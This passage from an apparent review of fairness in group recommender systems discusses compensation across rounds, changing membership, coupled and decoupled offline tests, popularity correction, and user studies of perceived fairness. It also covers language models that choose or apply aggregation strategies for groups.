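| Always action | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| A musical every fifth week | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.6 |
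| A musical every second week | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

A proportional rule would choose a musical every fifth week, which gives each person the same influence. Closing the satisfaction gap requires a musical every second week, which gives one friend as much influence as the other four together. Each round here has a gap of 1, so α is always 1 after the first round, and SDAA also chooses a musical every second week. This schedule has a higher F-score than the proportional one, at 0.67 against 0.50.

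Compensation also gives members a new reason to lie about their preferences, a tactic known in voting theory as free-riding. If three friends are certain to get an action film chosen, a fourth who also likes it can claim not to. The fourth still watches a film they like, but the system records a loss and compensates them later. Lying this way is easy in an app where people report what they thought after each film.

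### Members who leave before they are compensated

Later rounds can make up for a member's loss only if that member is still in the group. Stratigi and colleagues repeated their experiment, replacing one randomly chosen member with a new person after each round. Each member had a one in five chance of leaving before the next round, and about half of the original members would be gone after three changes.

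The table gives the F-scores after 15 rounds.

| Groups | Average | SDAA | SIAA | Average+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, one outlier | 0.732 | 0.748 | 0.760 | 0.756 |
| Films, two camps | 0.768 | 0.762 | 0.787 | 0.787 |
| Films, all dissimilar | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.781 | 0.784 |
| Books, one outlier | 0.539 | 0.561 | 0.593 | 0.602 |
| Books, two camps | 0.487 | 0.498 | 0.537 | 0.546 |
| Books, all dissimilar | 0.566 | 0.574 | 0.608 | 0.615 |

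SIAA and Average+ did best. Stratigi and colleagues write that Average outperformed SDAA when membership changed, but after 15 rounds it did so for only two of the three types of film group.

SDAA handles newcomers badly because they have no past satisfaction. The system treats this as very low satisfaction, which makes α as large as possible and gives the newcomer priority over someone who has been losing for weeks. Starting newcomers at the group's average satisfaction would avoid this.

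All the methods had higher F-scores in changing groups than in stable ones, but that does not mean changing groups are easier to treat fairly. Stratigi and colleagues suggest that one reason for the higher scores is that newcomers bring new interests, so the system still has good items to offer them. The measure also counts only current members. Suppose u3 gets a film like i1 in the first week, with a satisfaction of 0.50, and then leaves. The system never makes up for that loss, and the gap no longer includes it. If dissatisfied people are more likely to leave, as seems plausible, a system could look fairer because its poor recommendations made them leave.

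Measuring fairness over everyone who was ever a member, for the rounds they attended, would still count the losses of people who have left. It would also favour balancing satisfaction within each round when a group may soon break up. Tourists on the last day of a trip, for example, have no later round for taking turns.

A system could instead carry people's losses over to their next group. The first paper by Stratigi and colleagues leaves open the question of how to satisfy someone who joins a different group every time without making that group less satisfied. If u3 joined new friends and the system gave u3 priority, the new friends would be less satisfied, to make up for u3's loss on a film that u1 and u2 enjoyed.

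## How the test design changes which method looks fair

Most comparisons so far come from offline tests, in which researchers run methods on stored ratings, without live users. Researchers usually have to invent the groups, and they judge how much each member would have liked the recommended list in one of two ways. The choice between these two ways can decide which method looks fairest.

### Groups made of strangers

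MovieLens records what people rated but not whom they watched it with, so researchers assemble groups from its users. To build a group with similar tastes, Kaya and colleagues start with a random user, then add random users whose ratings have a correlation above 0.3 with those of somebody already in the group. For a divergent group, the correlation must be below 0.1.

The rule compares a newcomer with only one existing member. The third person in a "similar" group may resemble the second but have little in common with the first. A newcomer to a "divergent" group may agree with all but one of its members. This may partly explain why the divergent groups were hardly more varied than random ones.

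Artificial groups also leave out the occasion. Rijlaarsdam, Scholten and Liem, in *Towards creating a non-synthetic group recommendation dataset*, object that much of the research combines individual ratings for a hypothetical occasion, without any group consuming anything and without accounting for differences in the groups' situations. For example, a parent's own ratings are weak evidence of what that parent wants to watch with a six-year-old.

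According to *A Flexible Recommendation System for Individuals and Groups*, people in the film dataset CAMRa2011 chose quite different things in groups than they did alone, whereas in data from the travel site Mafengwo, group choices stayed close to members' own tastes. A list that is fair by the members' solo ratings could therefore be unfair by their tastes in the group, and a test on artificial groups cannot show the difference.

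### What data on real groups exist

The same paper, from September 2026, names CAMRa2011 and Mafengwo as the only two real datasets its authors know of that record individual choices, group choices and group membership. By the counts in Ma and Cheng, CAMRa2011 has 290 groups with about 500 recorded interactions each, but only 602 users, or about two per group. Mafengwo has more groups and 5,275 users, but only a few recorded choices per group. The paper's method needed more detail about the items than either dataset provides, so its authors generated artificial groups that imitate the behaviour in both.

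Xiao and colleagues found some real groups in MoviePilot, another film dataset, where a few users share accounts. Peska and Malecek note that these groups are few and that most have only two members.

A newer dataset comes from *GREAT* (2026), which describes a tool for studying groups while they use a recommender. The tool recorded what 72 people in 18 groups suggested, viewed and marked as favourites, and the data are available online. Eighteen groups are too few to separate methods that differ by a few per cent. But records of this kind can show who proposed what before the group agreed, while a record of only the film a group chose doesn't show which members gave way.

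Tests on real groups can be misleading too. The scoring flaw that Ma and Cheng found, which counted ties as successes, affected tests on both CAMRa2011 and Mafengwo. After they removed the step that produced most of the ties, older methods often matched or beat recent ones. These tests measured accuracy, but a fairness measure calculated from the same rankings would have the same flaw.

### Two ways to score a list

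A coupled test judges the recommender and the group method together, against ratings that the recommender has not seen:

1. Hide some of each user's ratings, typically a fifth.
2. Train the recommender on the rest and predict every member's score for every film.
3. Give these scores to the group method, which returns a list of, say, 20 films.
4. Count how many films on the list each member rated 4 or 5 in the hidden data. A film the member never rated counts as not liked.
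5. Calculate the mean, the minimum and the min-max ratio for each group, and average them over all groups.

A decoupled test judges the group method alone. It needs no hidden ratings, because it treats the predicted scores as the members' true preferences:

1. Train the recommender and predict every member's score for every film.
2. Give these scores to the group method, which returns a list.
3. Calculate each member's utility from the same predicted scores.
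4. Summarise the utilities as in a coupled test.

Kaya et al. and Xiao et al. used coupled tests. Serbos, Sacharidis, and Malecek and Peska used decoupled tests, so their results are not directly comparable with those from the coupled tests.

The two tests can favour different methods, even for the three friends in the worked example. In a decoupled test, Average's list (i1, i2, i3) has a min-max ratio of 0.59 and turn-taking's list (i1, i2, i4) has 0.74, so turn-taking looks fairer. Now suppose the hidden data contain one liked film per person: i1 for u1, i2 for u2 and i3 for u3, who liked it more than the system predicted. In a coupled test, Average's list has a ratio of 1 because it gives everyone one liked film, while turn-taking's list has a ratio of 0 because it gives u3 none. But u3 may well love i4, as the system predicted, and never have rated it.

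### The bias in each test

Missing ratings do more harm in a coupled test than they would if they were missing at random, because people are more likely to have rated a popular film they like than an obscure one. Recommenders based on matrix factorisation also tend to place popular films near the top of people's lists. Peska and Malecek argue that this gives an unfair advantage to methods that pick each member's top predictions, such as turn-taking and GFAR. Those picks are often popular films, so the hidden data are more likely to contain a rating for them. A method may get no credit for recommending a less popular film that everyone would have enjoyed.

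The decoupled test has no missing ratings, but it is affected by every error in the predictions. Peska and Malecek worry mainly about a recommender that overestimates how much people like things. If it predicts that everybody mildly likes most films, a method that selects for agreement has many apparently acceptable films to choose from. The recommender in their experiment behaved rather like this, since it almost never predicted a negative score.

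A decoupled test is also somewhat circular for EP-FuzzDA. The algorithm is designed to give members equal totals of predicted relevance, and the test measures how equal those totals are. A good result shows that the algorithm works as intended, but not that the members would be equally happy with the list.

### Eight methods under both tests

Peska and Malecek ran both tests on the six methods that Kaya and colleagues had compared, plus two of their own, FuzzDA and EP-FuzzDA. They used the same film and song data, the same type of recommender, and up to 1,000 similar and 1,000 divergent groups of each size from two to eight.

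The table gives their results for similar groups of eight film viewers. In the coupled test, utility is the share of the 20 films that a member is known to like. In the decoupled test, it is the mean predicted score, so only the ratios are on the same scale in both tests.

| Method | Coupled: mean | Coupled: minimum | Coupled: ratio | Decoupled: mean | Decoupled: minimum | Decoupled: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
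| Average | 0.133 | 0.020 | 0.066 | 2.025 | 1.282 | 0.462 |
| Turn-taking | 0.133 | 0.036 | 0.139 | 1.546 | 1.059 | 0.515 |
| SPGreedy | 0.138 | 0.029 | 0.097 | 1.905 | 1.272 | 0.498 |
| GreedyLM | 0.140 | 0.029 | 0.096 | 1.918 | 1.336 | 0.530 |
| XPO | 0.147 | 0.039 | 0.133 | 1.712 | 1.165 | 0.516 |
| GFAR | 0.147 | 0.040 | 0.137 | 1.705 | 1.148 | 0.509 |
| FuzzDA | 0.116 | 0.017 | 0.057 | 1.833 | 1.136 | 0.428 |
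| EP-FuzzDA | 0.119 | 0.024 | 0.094 | 1.940 | 1.609 | 0.730 |

EP-FuzzDA has by far the best ratio in the decoupled test but only the sixth best in the coupled test, where turn-taking leads. On the song data, EP-FuzzDA also ranks first in the decoupled test and sixth in the coupled test, where its ratio is 0.235 and turn-taking's is 0.321.

On films, the eight methods' mean utilities in the two tests had a correlation of −0.32, and their mean nDCG scores had a correlation of −0.29. A good mean in one test was therefore no reason to expect a good mean in the other. With only eight methods, correlations this weak could easily be chance, so they don't show that doing well in one test means doing badly in the other.

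The two tests agree more closely on the ratios than on the means. The correlation between their ratios, calculated from the table, is about 0.2, but it rises to about 0.8 without EP-FuzzDA. FuzzDA had the lowest ratio in both tests, and Average had the second lowest. On songs, Average had the lowest ratio in both. It is therefore one of the safer findings that Average divides utility unequally in groups like these, while only the decoupled test supports EP-FuzzDA.

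Both tests give turn-taking a better ratio than Average, but the worst-served member gains from it only in the coupled test, where the mean stays the same. In the decoupled test, the worst-served member loses, with an average minimum of 1.059 under turn-taking and 1.282 under Average. The ratio improves there only because the best-served member loses proportionally more. Bauer, Said and Zangerle warn about this way of "cheating" a fairness metric in *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*, a report from a 2024 research seminar, and recommend always reporting utility too.

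### Why the coupled ratios are so low

No method in the table has a coupled ratio above 0.14, even though the groups have similar tastes. The main reason, as in the test by Kaya and colleagues, is that the hidden data are sparse, and a single member without a known liked film makes the ratio 0.

The hidden data contain only about 19 liked films per user. In a list of 20, the Average method includes a mean of 2.7 films that a member is known to like (a score of 0.133), but only 0.4 for the worst-served member (0.020). GFAR has the best minimum, yet its worst-served member still gets an average of only 0.8. The ratio therefore compares very small whole numbers.

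A perfectly fair list can fail such a test. Suppose that each of eight friends would enjoy exactly ten of the 20 films, so the true ratio is 1, and that each of those ten films has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in the friend's hidden ratings. The chance that none of them appears is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. If the friends' ratings are independent, the chance that all eight have at least one such film in their hidden ratings is only about 3 per cent. In the other 97 per cent of cases, the measured ratio is 0, or undefined if no friend has one of these films in their hidden ratings.

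Larger groups make this worse. If each member has a 72 per cent chance of at least one known liked film, as in Kaya and colleagues' random groups of eight under Average, the chance that every member has one is 52 per cent in a group of two and 7 per cent in a group of eight. Testing more groups makes the average more precise but doesn't solve the problem, because the same ratings are still missing. More ratings per person would help. The song data had about 50 per cent more liked items per user, and its coupled ratios ranged from 0.18 to 0.32.

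### Correcting for popularity

If the bias towards popular films explains why the tests disagree, correcting for it should make their results more similar. Peska and Malecek tried a correction by Yang and colleagues, which gives more weight to a film the user is known to like if people rarely rate it. It assumes that each recorded like for an obscure film represents many unrecorded ones.

The corrected utility of a list for one member is

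(sum of value ÷ P over the known liked films on the list) ÷ (sum of 1 ÷ P over all the member's known liked films),

where value is what the film would count for in the ordinary coupled test, and P is an estimate of how likely the data are to contain a rating for it. P is proportional to the film's number of ratings raised to the power (γ + 1) ÷ 2. The constant γ sets the strength of the correction, and Peska and Malecek tried eight values from 0.5 to 4.

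The choice of γ strongly affects how much each film counts. The ordinary test gives a film with 50 ratings the same weight as one with 800. The less popular film counts 8 times as much as the other when γ is 0.5, 16 times as much when γ is 1, and 1,024 times as much when γ is 4. With γ at 4, a member's score depends almost entirely on the least popular films among their hidden ratings. The experiment shows what happens as γ changes but not which value is right.

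For similar groups, the correction worked much as Peska and Malecek had expected. As γ rose, turn-taking, GFAR and XPO did worse relative to the other methods, and Average, FuzzDA and EP-FuzzDA did better. With γ at 4, the ranking was fairly close to that of the decoupled test. For minimum utility on songs in groups of eight, the two rankings agreed on the order of 24 of the 28 pairs of methods (a Kendall correlation of 0.71). Popularity bias therefore plausibly explains much of the disagreement between the tests for similar groups.

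It does not explain the results for divergent groups. For these groups, the uncorrected tests already agreed better, with positive correlations in most cases, though they still ranked different methods first. On films, the correction lowered GFAR's relative mean nDCG and raised EP-FuzzDA's, as before, but this time it also lowered Average's and FuzzDA's. With γ at 4, the corrected and decoupled rankings for groups of eight agreed on only 8 of the 28 pairs of methods (a correlation of −0.43). For minimum utility on songs, changing γ made little difference, and the results stayed close to those of the ordinary coupled test.

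Peska and Malecek suggest that people with different tastes may have few liked films in common in the hidden data, so the correction has few such films to reward. The recommender may be right that other films would suit the whole group, in which case the decoupled test is more accurate. Or it may be overestimating how much people would like those films, in which case the agreement exists only in the predictions. The experiment can't show which is true. It also used only one type of recommender, and Peska and Malecek call the work preliminary.

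### Current advice on testing fairness

Bauer and colleagues advise researchers to test the whole system, because making one component fairer does not guarantee a fairer result. They also recommend checking separately that the changed component behaves as intended. A coupled test can stand in for the whole system and a decoupled test can check the component, which is a good reason to run both. The evidence for GFAR comes mainly from coupled tests and the evidence for EP-FuzzDA mainly from decoupled ones, so there isn't strong support for calling either the fairest method overall.

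According to the report, researchers should also choose data because they suit the question, not because they are available. Groups of strangers drawn from MovieLens only partly meet this standard. Researchers should also explain how they handle missing data and awkward cases. For example, if nobody in a group has a known liked film, researchers can count the group as 0, count it as 1 or leave it out, and their choice affects the average min-max ratio.

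Some fairness metrics have a best or worst score that no result can reach. *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) describes rescaling them so that 0 and 1 match the fairest and least fair results possible. The hidden ratings may likewise make a coupled ratio of 1 impossible for any list, so a ratio of 0.139 may be less poor than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers could similarly report the highest ratio that any list of 20 could have achieved on the same hidden ratings.

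None of this would show which test better predicts what real groups experience. In 2021, Peska and Malecek did not know that, or whether members of real groups tend to be similar or divergent, and they proposed a study with real users to find out.

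## Which recommendations people judge to be fair

An offline test can measure how evenly a method divides utility, but not whether people would consider the result fair. To find that out, researchers can show people a group's ratings and a recommendation, and ask whether the recommendation is fair.

Barile et al. (2023) did this in two experiments, reported in *Evaluating explainable social choice-based aggregation strategies for group recommendation*. The larger one had 288 participants recruited online. Each participant saw four invented groups of five friends who had dinner together every month and had rated ten restaurants from 1 to 5. The friends had already visited the first three restaurants on a strategy's list, and the system now recommended the fourth.

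The four groups had different patterns of taste, called group configurations. All five friends had similar ratings in the uniform group and different ratings in the divergent group. The minority group had four friends with similar ratings and one outlier. The coalitional group had two camps, one of two friends and one of three.

Participants rated how far they agreed, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), that the recommendation was fair to all the members, that the members would agree on it, and that the members would be satisfied with it. Each participant saw all four groups but only one of six strategies. Forty-eight people judged each strategy, giving 1,152 assessments in total.

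In 60 per cent of the assessments, participants at least somewhat agreed that the recommendation was fair. With the four groups combined, they judged turn-taking and Average (here, the sum of the ratings) fairer than Most Pleasure and Approval Voting. They also judged turn-taking fairer than Least Misery, and Majority fairer than Approval Voting.

The ranking changed from group to group, however:

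- In the uniform group, turn-taking and Most Pleasure received the best ratings.
- In the coalitional group, turn-taking and Majority did best, followed by Least Misery.
- In the minority group, Most Pleasure did clearly worse than the other five, which were hard to separate.
- In the divergent group, participants judged Average fairer than Least Misery.

Half of the participants also read a sentence explaining the strategy, for example, that the restaurant had the highest total rating. The explanation made no significant difference to perceived fairness.

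Barile et al. conclude that Most Pleasure suits uniform groups but not minority groups, turn-taking suits uniform and coalitional groups, and Average is a reasonable choice when the group's configuration is unclear. This advice is based on only one table of ratings per configuration, and some of the results depend on details of those tables.

In the uniform group, for example, Average and turn-taking chose the same four restaurants in a different order. Average recommended restaurant 6, which all the friends rated 4 or 5, for the second evening, so participants judged Average on restaurant 8, which two of the friends rated 2. Turn-taking recommended restaurant 8 for the second evening, so participants judged it on restaurant 6.

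Most Pleasure might have looked like a good strategy for the minority group if the restaurants had been numbered differently. Eight of the ten restaurants had at least one rating of 5, so they tied for first place, and the study listed them in numerical order. The fourth was restaurant 6, which one friend rated 5 and the other four rated 1. The fifth was restaurant 7, which had the highest mean and no rating below 3.

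### Whether the gap predicts these judgements

Few studies have compared a calculated measure of fairness with people's judgements. Barile et al. did not calculate the min-max gap, but they published the ratings, so a rough check is possible if each friend's rating of the recommended restaurant is treated as that friend's utility.

The researchers' smaller experiment supports using the gap between the least and most satisfied members to measure fairness. In it, 399 people judged recommendations for four friends choosing among three restaurants. The friends' ratings were 2, 2, 4 and 4 for restaurant A; 1, 4, 4 and 4 for B; and 5, 1, 1 and 1 for C. Least Misery recommended A, Most Pleasure recommended C, and Average, Approval Voting and Majority recommended B.

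The gaps are 2 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C. Participants judged C the least fair by a wide margin, and judged A fairer than B when B came from Approval Voting or Majority. Ranking by mean utility would put B ahead of A, since B's mean is 3.25 and A's is 3. But the difference in judged fairness between A and B was not significant when B came from Average, although B was the same restaurant, so the difference can't have been very large.

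The results of the larger experiment are more mixed. The table lists the five friends' ratings, from lowest to highest, for each restaurant that participants judged.

| Group | Strategy | Ratings | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Turn-taking, Most Pleasure | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Uniform | Average, Majority | 2, 2, 3, 5, 5 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Uniform | Approval Voting, Least Misery | 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.2 | 3 |
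| Coalitional | Turn-taking, Majority | 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.2 | 1 |
| Coalitional | Least Misery, Most Pleasure | 2, 3, 3, 3, 5 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Coalitional | Approval Voting | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Coalitional | Average | 1, 2, 4, 4, 5 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Minority | Least Misery | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Minority | Majority | 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Minority | Average, turn-taking | 1, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 3.6 | 4 |
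| Minority | Approval Voting | 1, 3, 5, 5, 5 | 3.8 | 4 |
| Minority | Most Pleasure | 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 | 1.8 | 4 |
| Divergent | Average | 1, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Divergent | Least Misery | 1, 2, 4, 4, 5 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Divergent | Turn-taking, Approval Voting | 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| Divergent | Most Pleasure | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| Divergent | Majority | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 4 |

In the uniform and coalitional groups, the restaurants with the smallest gap received the best ratings. They also had the highest means, so either the gap or the mean could explain the ratings.

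In the minority group, the gap matched participants' fairness judgments poorly. Least Misery had by far the smallest gap, but it chose a restaurant that was mediocre for everyone, and participants did not judge it clearly fairer than strategies with gaps of 3 or 4. Approval Voting and Most Pleasure had the same gap, minimum, ratio and variance (2.56), yet participants rated Most Pleasure, which disappointed four friends rather than one, much lower.

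In the divergent group, every restaurant had a gap of 4 and a minimum rating of 1, so neither measure could predict a difference in judged fairness. Participants still judged Average fairer than Least Misery, although the restaurants chosen by these two strategies also had the same mean rating. They may have counted unhappy friends, since Average's restaurant had one rating below 3 and Least Misery's had two. But that rule fails in the smaller experiment, where restaurant A had two ratings below 3 and restaurant B had one.

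Participants might also have considered all four dinners. In the coalitional group, Least Misery and Most Pleasure recommended the same restaurant, but Least Misery received better ratings. The largest gap between the friends' mean ratings over the four dinners was 0.75 under Least Misery and 2 under Most Pleasure, so the earlier dinners may have influenced participants' judgement. The earlier dinners seem to have mattered little elsewhere. In the divergent group, participants preferred Average even though the gap over the four dinners was 2.5 under Average and 1.25 under Least Misery.

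Perhaps people care about the gap when two recommendations are about equally good, but do not call a poor recommendation fair just because it is equally poor for everyone. That would explain the results for both restaurant A and the minority group. With so few cases, this is only a guess. A proper test would vary the gap while keeping the mean and the minimum fixed.

### Learning from the judgements themselves

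If no formula captures what people call fair, a system could try to learn it from their ratings. Waterschoot and colleagues did this in July 2026, using the 1,152 assessments from the larger experiment. Their method has four steps:

1. Set aside 890 of the assessments for training.
2. Have a large language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, write short reasons for the scores people gave, such as that a certain member dislikes the restaurant. Several versions for each assessment produced 5,318 training examples.
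3. Train two smaller language models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, to write such reasons and give scores for fairness, satisfaction and consensus.
4. For a new group, have the trained model score each of the six strategies' recommendations five times. The system uses the strategy with the highest average over all three kinds of score.

The system therefore doesn't optimise fairness alone, and it can't recommend anything that none of the six strategies would.

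To check the training, Waterschoot and colleagues compared the models' scores with people's by Wasserstein distance, which is how far scores would have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other. For fairness, the untrained Llama was 1.57 points away because it gave nearly everything a high score, with a mean of 1.82 against people's 0.55. The trained OLMo was closest, at 0.70 points, and the researchers used it for the rest of the study. Training brought Llama only to 0.96 points, which was still further from people's scores than the untrained OLMo (0.88). Larger untrained models, with up to 235 billion parameters, were also further from people's ratings than the trained ones.

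This check is limited because it compares the overall mix of scores on 1,180 new scenarios that no person had rated. A model that assigned scores at random, in the same proportions as people do, would also do well. The training data were also narrow, since the many opinions they contained covered just 24 situations, made up of four groups and six strategies.

A designer who knows which kind of fairness to aim for may not need such training. *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) studied how language models divide resources. It found that the best way to make a model follow a particular criterion was to state it as a mathematical objective and leave out the word "fairness", because including the word brought in other notions of fairness from the model. This method doesn't help when the aim is to match people's judgements and nobody can write down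 the criterion they use.

### What new participants thought of the model's choices

A new experiment tested the model with 284 participants and 16 new groups, four for each configuration. It had the same format as the earlier one, except that some participants saw the strategy the model had chosen for each group. The table gives the mean ratings on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Strategy | Fairness | Satisfaction | Consensus |
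|---|---|---|---|
| Model's choice | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Turn-taking | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Least Misery | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Approval Voting | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Majority | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Most Pleasure | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

People rated the model's choices highest for fairness and consensus, and just below turn-taking for satisfaction. Even so, a mean of 0.82 is slightly below "somewhat agree".

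The lead over turn-taking could easily be due to chance. About 40 people judged each option, giving about 160 ratings with a standard deviation of about 1.7. Even if all those ratings were independent, the difference between two means would have a standard error of about 0.19, and the lead is 0.21. Across all groups, Waterschoot and colleagues report only Majority as significantly less fair than the model's choice.

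The model did better in coalitional groups, where participants judged its choices significantly fairer than those of Average and Approval Voting. It used a different strategy for each of the four coalitional groups: Average, turn-taking, Least Misery and Majority. For minority groups it used only Average and turn-taking, and it used Most Pleasure only for uniform groups.

The researchers then ran the system on 40 more groups, without human judges. It again chose a wide range of strategies for the coalitional groups. Knowing that a group has two camps may therefore not be enough to pick a strategy, because the best choice also depends on the members' ratings.

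The experiment doesn't show that this requires a language model, because Waterschoot and colleagues compared the model only with fixed strategies. They didn't test the obvious alternative, a simple rule based on the earlier advice, such as turn-taking for uniform and coalitional groups and Average for the rest. That rule would take almost no time to compute, whereas the model needs 30 assessments per group and can take several minutes. Neither study included methods designed for fairness, such as GFAR or EP-FuzzDA.

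### Why there may be no single best rule

Waterschoot and colleagues used analysis of variance on the ratings, which compares the differences between averages with those expected from chance alone. The resulting number, F, is about 1 if there is no real effect. Because they ran the analysis three times, for fairness, satisfaction and consensus, they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.017.

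The new experiment found no significant effect of strategy on fairness (F = 1.98, p = 0.068), but this doesn't prove that the strategies are equally fair. If all seven options were equally fair on average, differences at least this large would appear about 7 per cent of the time. The 2023 experiment found a significant effect (F = 6.36), but it used only one group per configuration, so the result may partly reflect the four tables it used. For consensus, the effect of strategy was significant in the new experiment too (p = 0.012).

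Group configuration had a much clearer effect (F = 49.69). In 2023, participants had rated recommendations for divergent and minority groups lower than those for uniform and coalitional groups, whatever the strategy. A better strategy can't increase the number of options that suit everyone, which is small for some groups.

The study was better at detecting effects of configuration than effects of strategy, because each participant saw all four configurations but only one strategy. A generous rater raised the scores for all four configurations equally, whereas differences in generosity between raters added noise to the comparison between strategies. The two F values therefore do not show that configuration matters 25 times as much as strategy.

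The interaction between strategy and configuration (F = 5.18, p < 0.001) is the most important result for choosing a rule. It means that the differences between strategies depend on the kind of group, so a strategy's overall mean depends on the mix of groups in the test. Both experiments gave the four configurations equal weight, but an app used mainly by close friends might serve mostly uniform groups, and one for tour parties might serve many divergent ones. The six strategies could then rank differently, even if people judged each recommendation the same way.

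Turn-taking and Average are still reasonable defaults, since they had the highest fairness ratings of the fixed strategies in the new experiment and did well in the old one. But a strategy with high ratings overall can still be a poor choice for a particular group, as Average was for the coalitional group in 2023.

### Outsiders and members

The participants in these experiments judged recommendations of unnamed restaurants for invented people, so they had no stake in the outcome and could consider everyone's ratings with equal detachment. Barile et al. expect that group members would judge differently, especially when the recommendation isn't the best one for them, but it is hard to say in which direction. A member who loses out may resent it more than an outsider would, but in the travel experiment by Delic and colleagues, about half of the members who lost out were highly satisfied with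 the group's decision.

Few studies have had members judge recommendations for their own group. One is *Critical reflections on user studies' evaluation methods for group recommender systems* (Barile, Hurlin and others, 2026), in which participants entered their own ratings and took part as members. Waterschoot and colleagues, who cite it, report that turn-taking and Average did consistently well there too, which suggests that the results from outsiders are not entirely misleading.

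Mezei and Eickhoff (2017), in *Evaluating Music Recommender Systems for Groups*, recorded the individual and shared music preferences of real groups and used them to compare recommendation methods. Such data can show whether a method predicts what a group likes together, but not whether each member thinks the choice is fair. The closest evidence on fairness comes from the Spliddit studies, where people rated the fairness of shares they had actually received. However, an algorithm that divides snacks and chores can give each person something different, while a group recommender chooses the same item for everyone.

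It is also unclear how far the participants' ratings of fairness reflected fairness itself. In the 2023 data, the correlations between ratings of fairness, satisfaction and consensus ranged from 0.71 to 0.83, so any two of these ratings shared between half and two-thirds of their variation. Someone who thinks a restaurant is a good choice may simply agree with all three statements, which would help explain why a high mean often mattered more than a small gap. The ratings did differ in the smaller experiment, where participants judged Least Misery's restaurant fairer than Majority's but did not expect the friends to be significantly more satisfied with it.

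Small changes in how a study is designed can also change its results. An earlier study by Tran and colleagues used the same four friends and three restaurants, but Least Misery did worse than Average, Approval Voting and Majority. In that study, each person saw all six strategies and rated the explanations instead of the recommendations. Barile et al. suspect that people judged later explanations against the first ones they read.

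Finally, all of these results concern restaurants, where a bad choice spoils only one evening. Felfernig and colleagues describe a study in which people preferred different strategies for choosing cars, apartments and financial services, where more is at stake, than for choosing restaurants and films. A model trained on opinions about restaurants could therefore select the wrong strategy for a group choosing an apartment.

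## When a language model chooses for the group

The model that Waterschoot and colleagues trained on people's fairness ratings could choose only among six known strategies, but a general-purpose chatbot isn't limited to a fixed set. Three friends can paste in their ratings, or describe what each feels like watching, and ask for one film. Research systems often work the same way, according to *Enhancing Group Recommendation with Memory-Augmented Reasoning in LLM Agent* (2026). They give a language model the histories of the group and its members, and it returns a recommendation and a reason for it.

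Such a prompt doesn't specify whose preference should give way. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, an audit from August 2026, includes a case with two people and five options. Option C scores 1 for the person asking and 9 for the other person, while option D scores 4 for both. Average favours C, with a total of 10 against 8, and Least Misery favours D. When the prompt let the model decide how to combine the scores, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C, and Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D. The min-max gap between the two people was therefore 8 or 0, depending on which model they used.

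### Applying a named strategy

A group can decide how a model combines its members' ratings by naming a strategy in the prompt, provided the model applies it correctly. In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) tested whether four models small enough to run locally could do this. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. They generated 1,000 groups of two, four or eight people with random ratings for 5 to 50 items, so a prompt contained between 10 and 400 ratings. Each prompt described Average (computed as a sum), Approval Voting, Least Misery or Most Pleasure, and asked for the winning item.

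Phi-4 was right in 83 per cent of cases, Mistral in 73 per cent, and Llama and Gemma in 56 per cent each. Phi-4 made almost no mistakes with up to 80 ratings, but all four models did worse with 100 or more. The table shows Phi-4's accuracy for groups choosing among 50 items.

| Ratings in the prompt | Listed by item | Listed by member | Listed by item, with three solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
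| 100 (two members) | 74% | 59% | 93% |
| 200 (four members) | 53% | 24% | 92% |
| 400 (eight members) | 40% | 16% | 71% |

Listing the ratings by item probably helped because every strategy in the test combines the ratings of one item at a time, and this format puts those ratings side by side. Using film titles instead of anonymous labels, or asking for an explanation, made little difference.

The models had the most trouble with Least Misery, the strategy meant to protect the least satisfied member. Averaged over the four models, accuracy was 58 per cent for Least Misery and 82 per cent for Most Pleasure. Ties explain part of this difference, because the researchers accepted any tied winner. If eight people give random whole-number ratings from 0 to 10, about half of 50 items will have at least one 10, so a random guess would be correct under Most Pleasure about half the time.

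Newer models have improved on these results, at least for small groups. In the August 2026 audit, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus applied Average and Least Misery correctly in all 1,500 trials. Those trials had only two people and five options, a size that Phi-4 could already handle, so they don't show how accurately the newer models would handle 400 ratings. That may not matter much in practice, because an ordinary program can apply any of these strategies to 400 ratings without error, and a model that can run code can call one.

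### When nobody names a strategy

Antonela Tommasel's *Fairness Matters*, from October 2024, is an early study of how fairly language models choose for a group. According to Waterschoot and colleagues, it compared film recommendations from three language models with those of the sum strategy, with and without users' sensitive attributes in the prompt. Quantum Zeitgeist's *LLMs Impact Group Recommendation Fairness* reports that these attributes interacted with the models and affected the recommendations. A member could therefore lose out because of a personal detail in the prompt, even if everyone's ratings stayed the same. The finding is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns models from 2024 or earlier.

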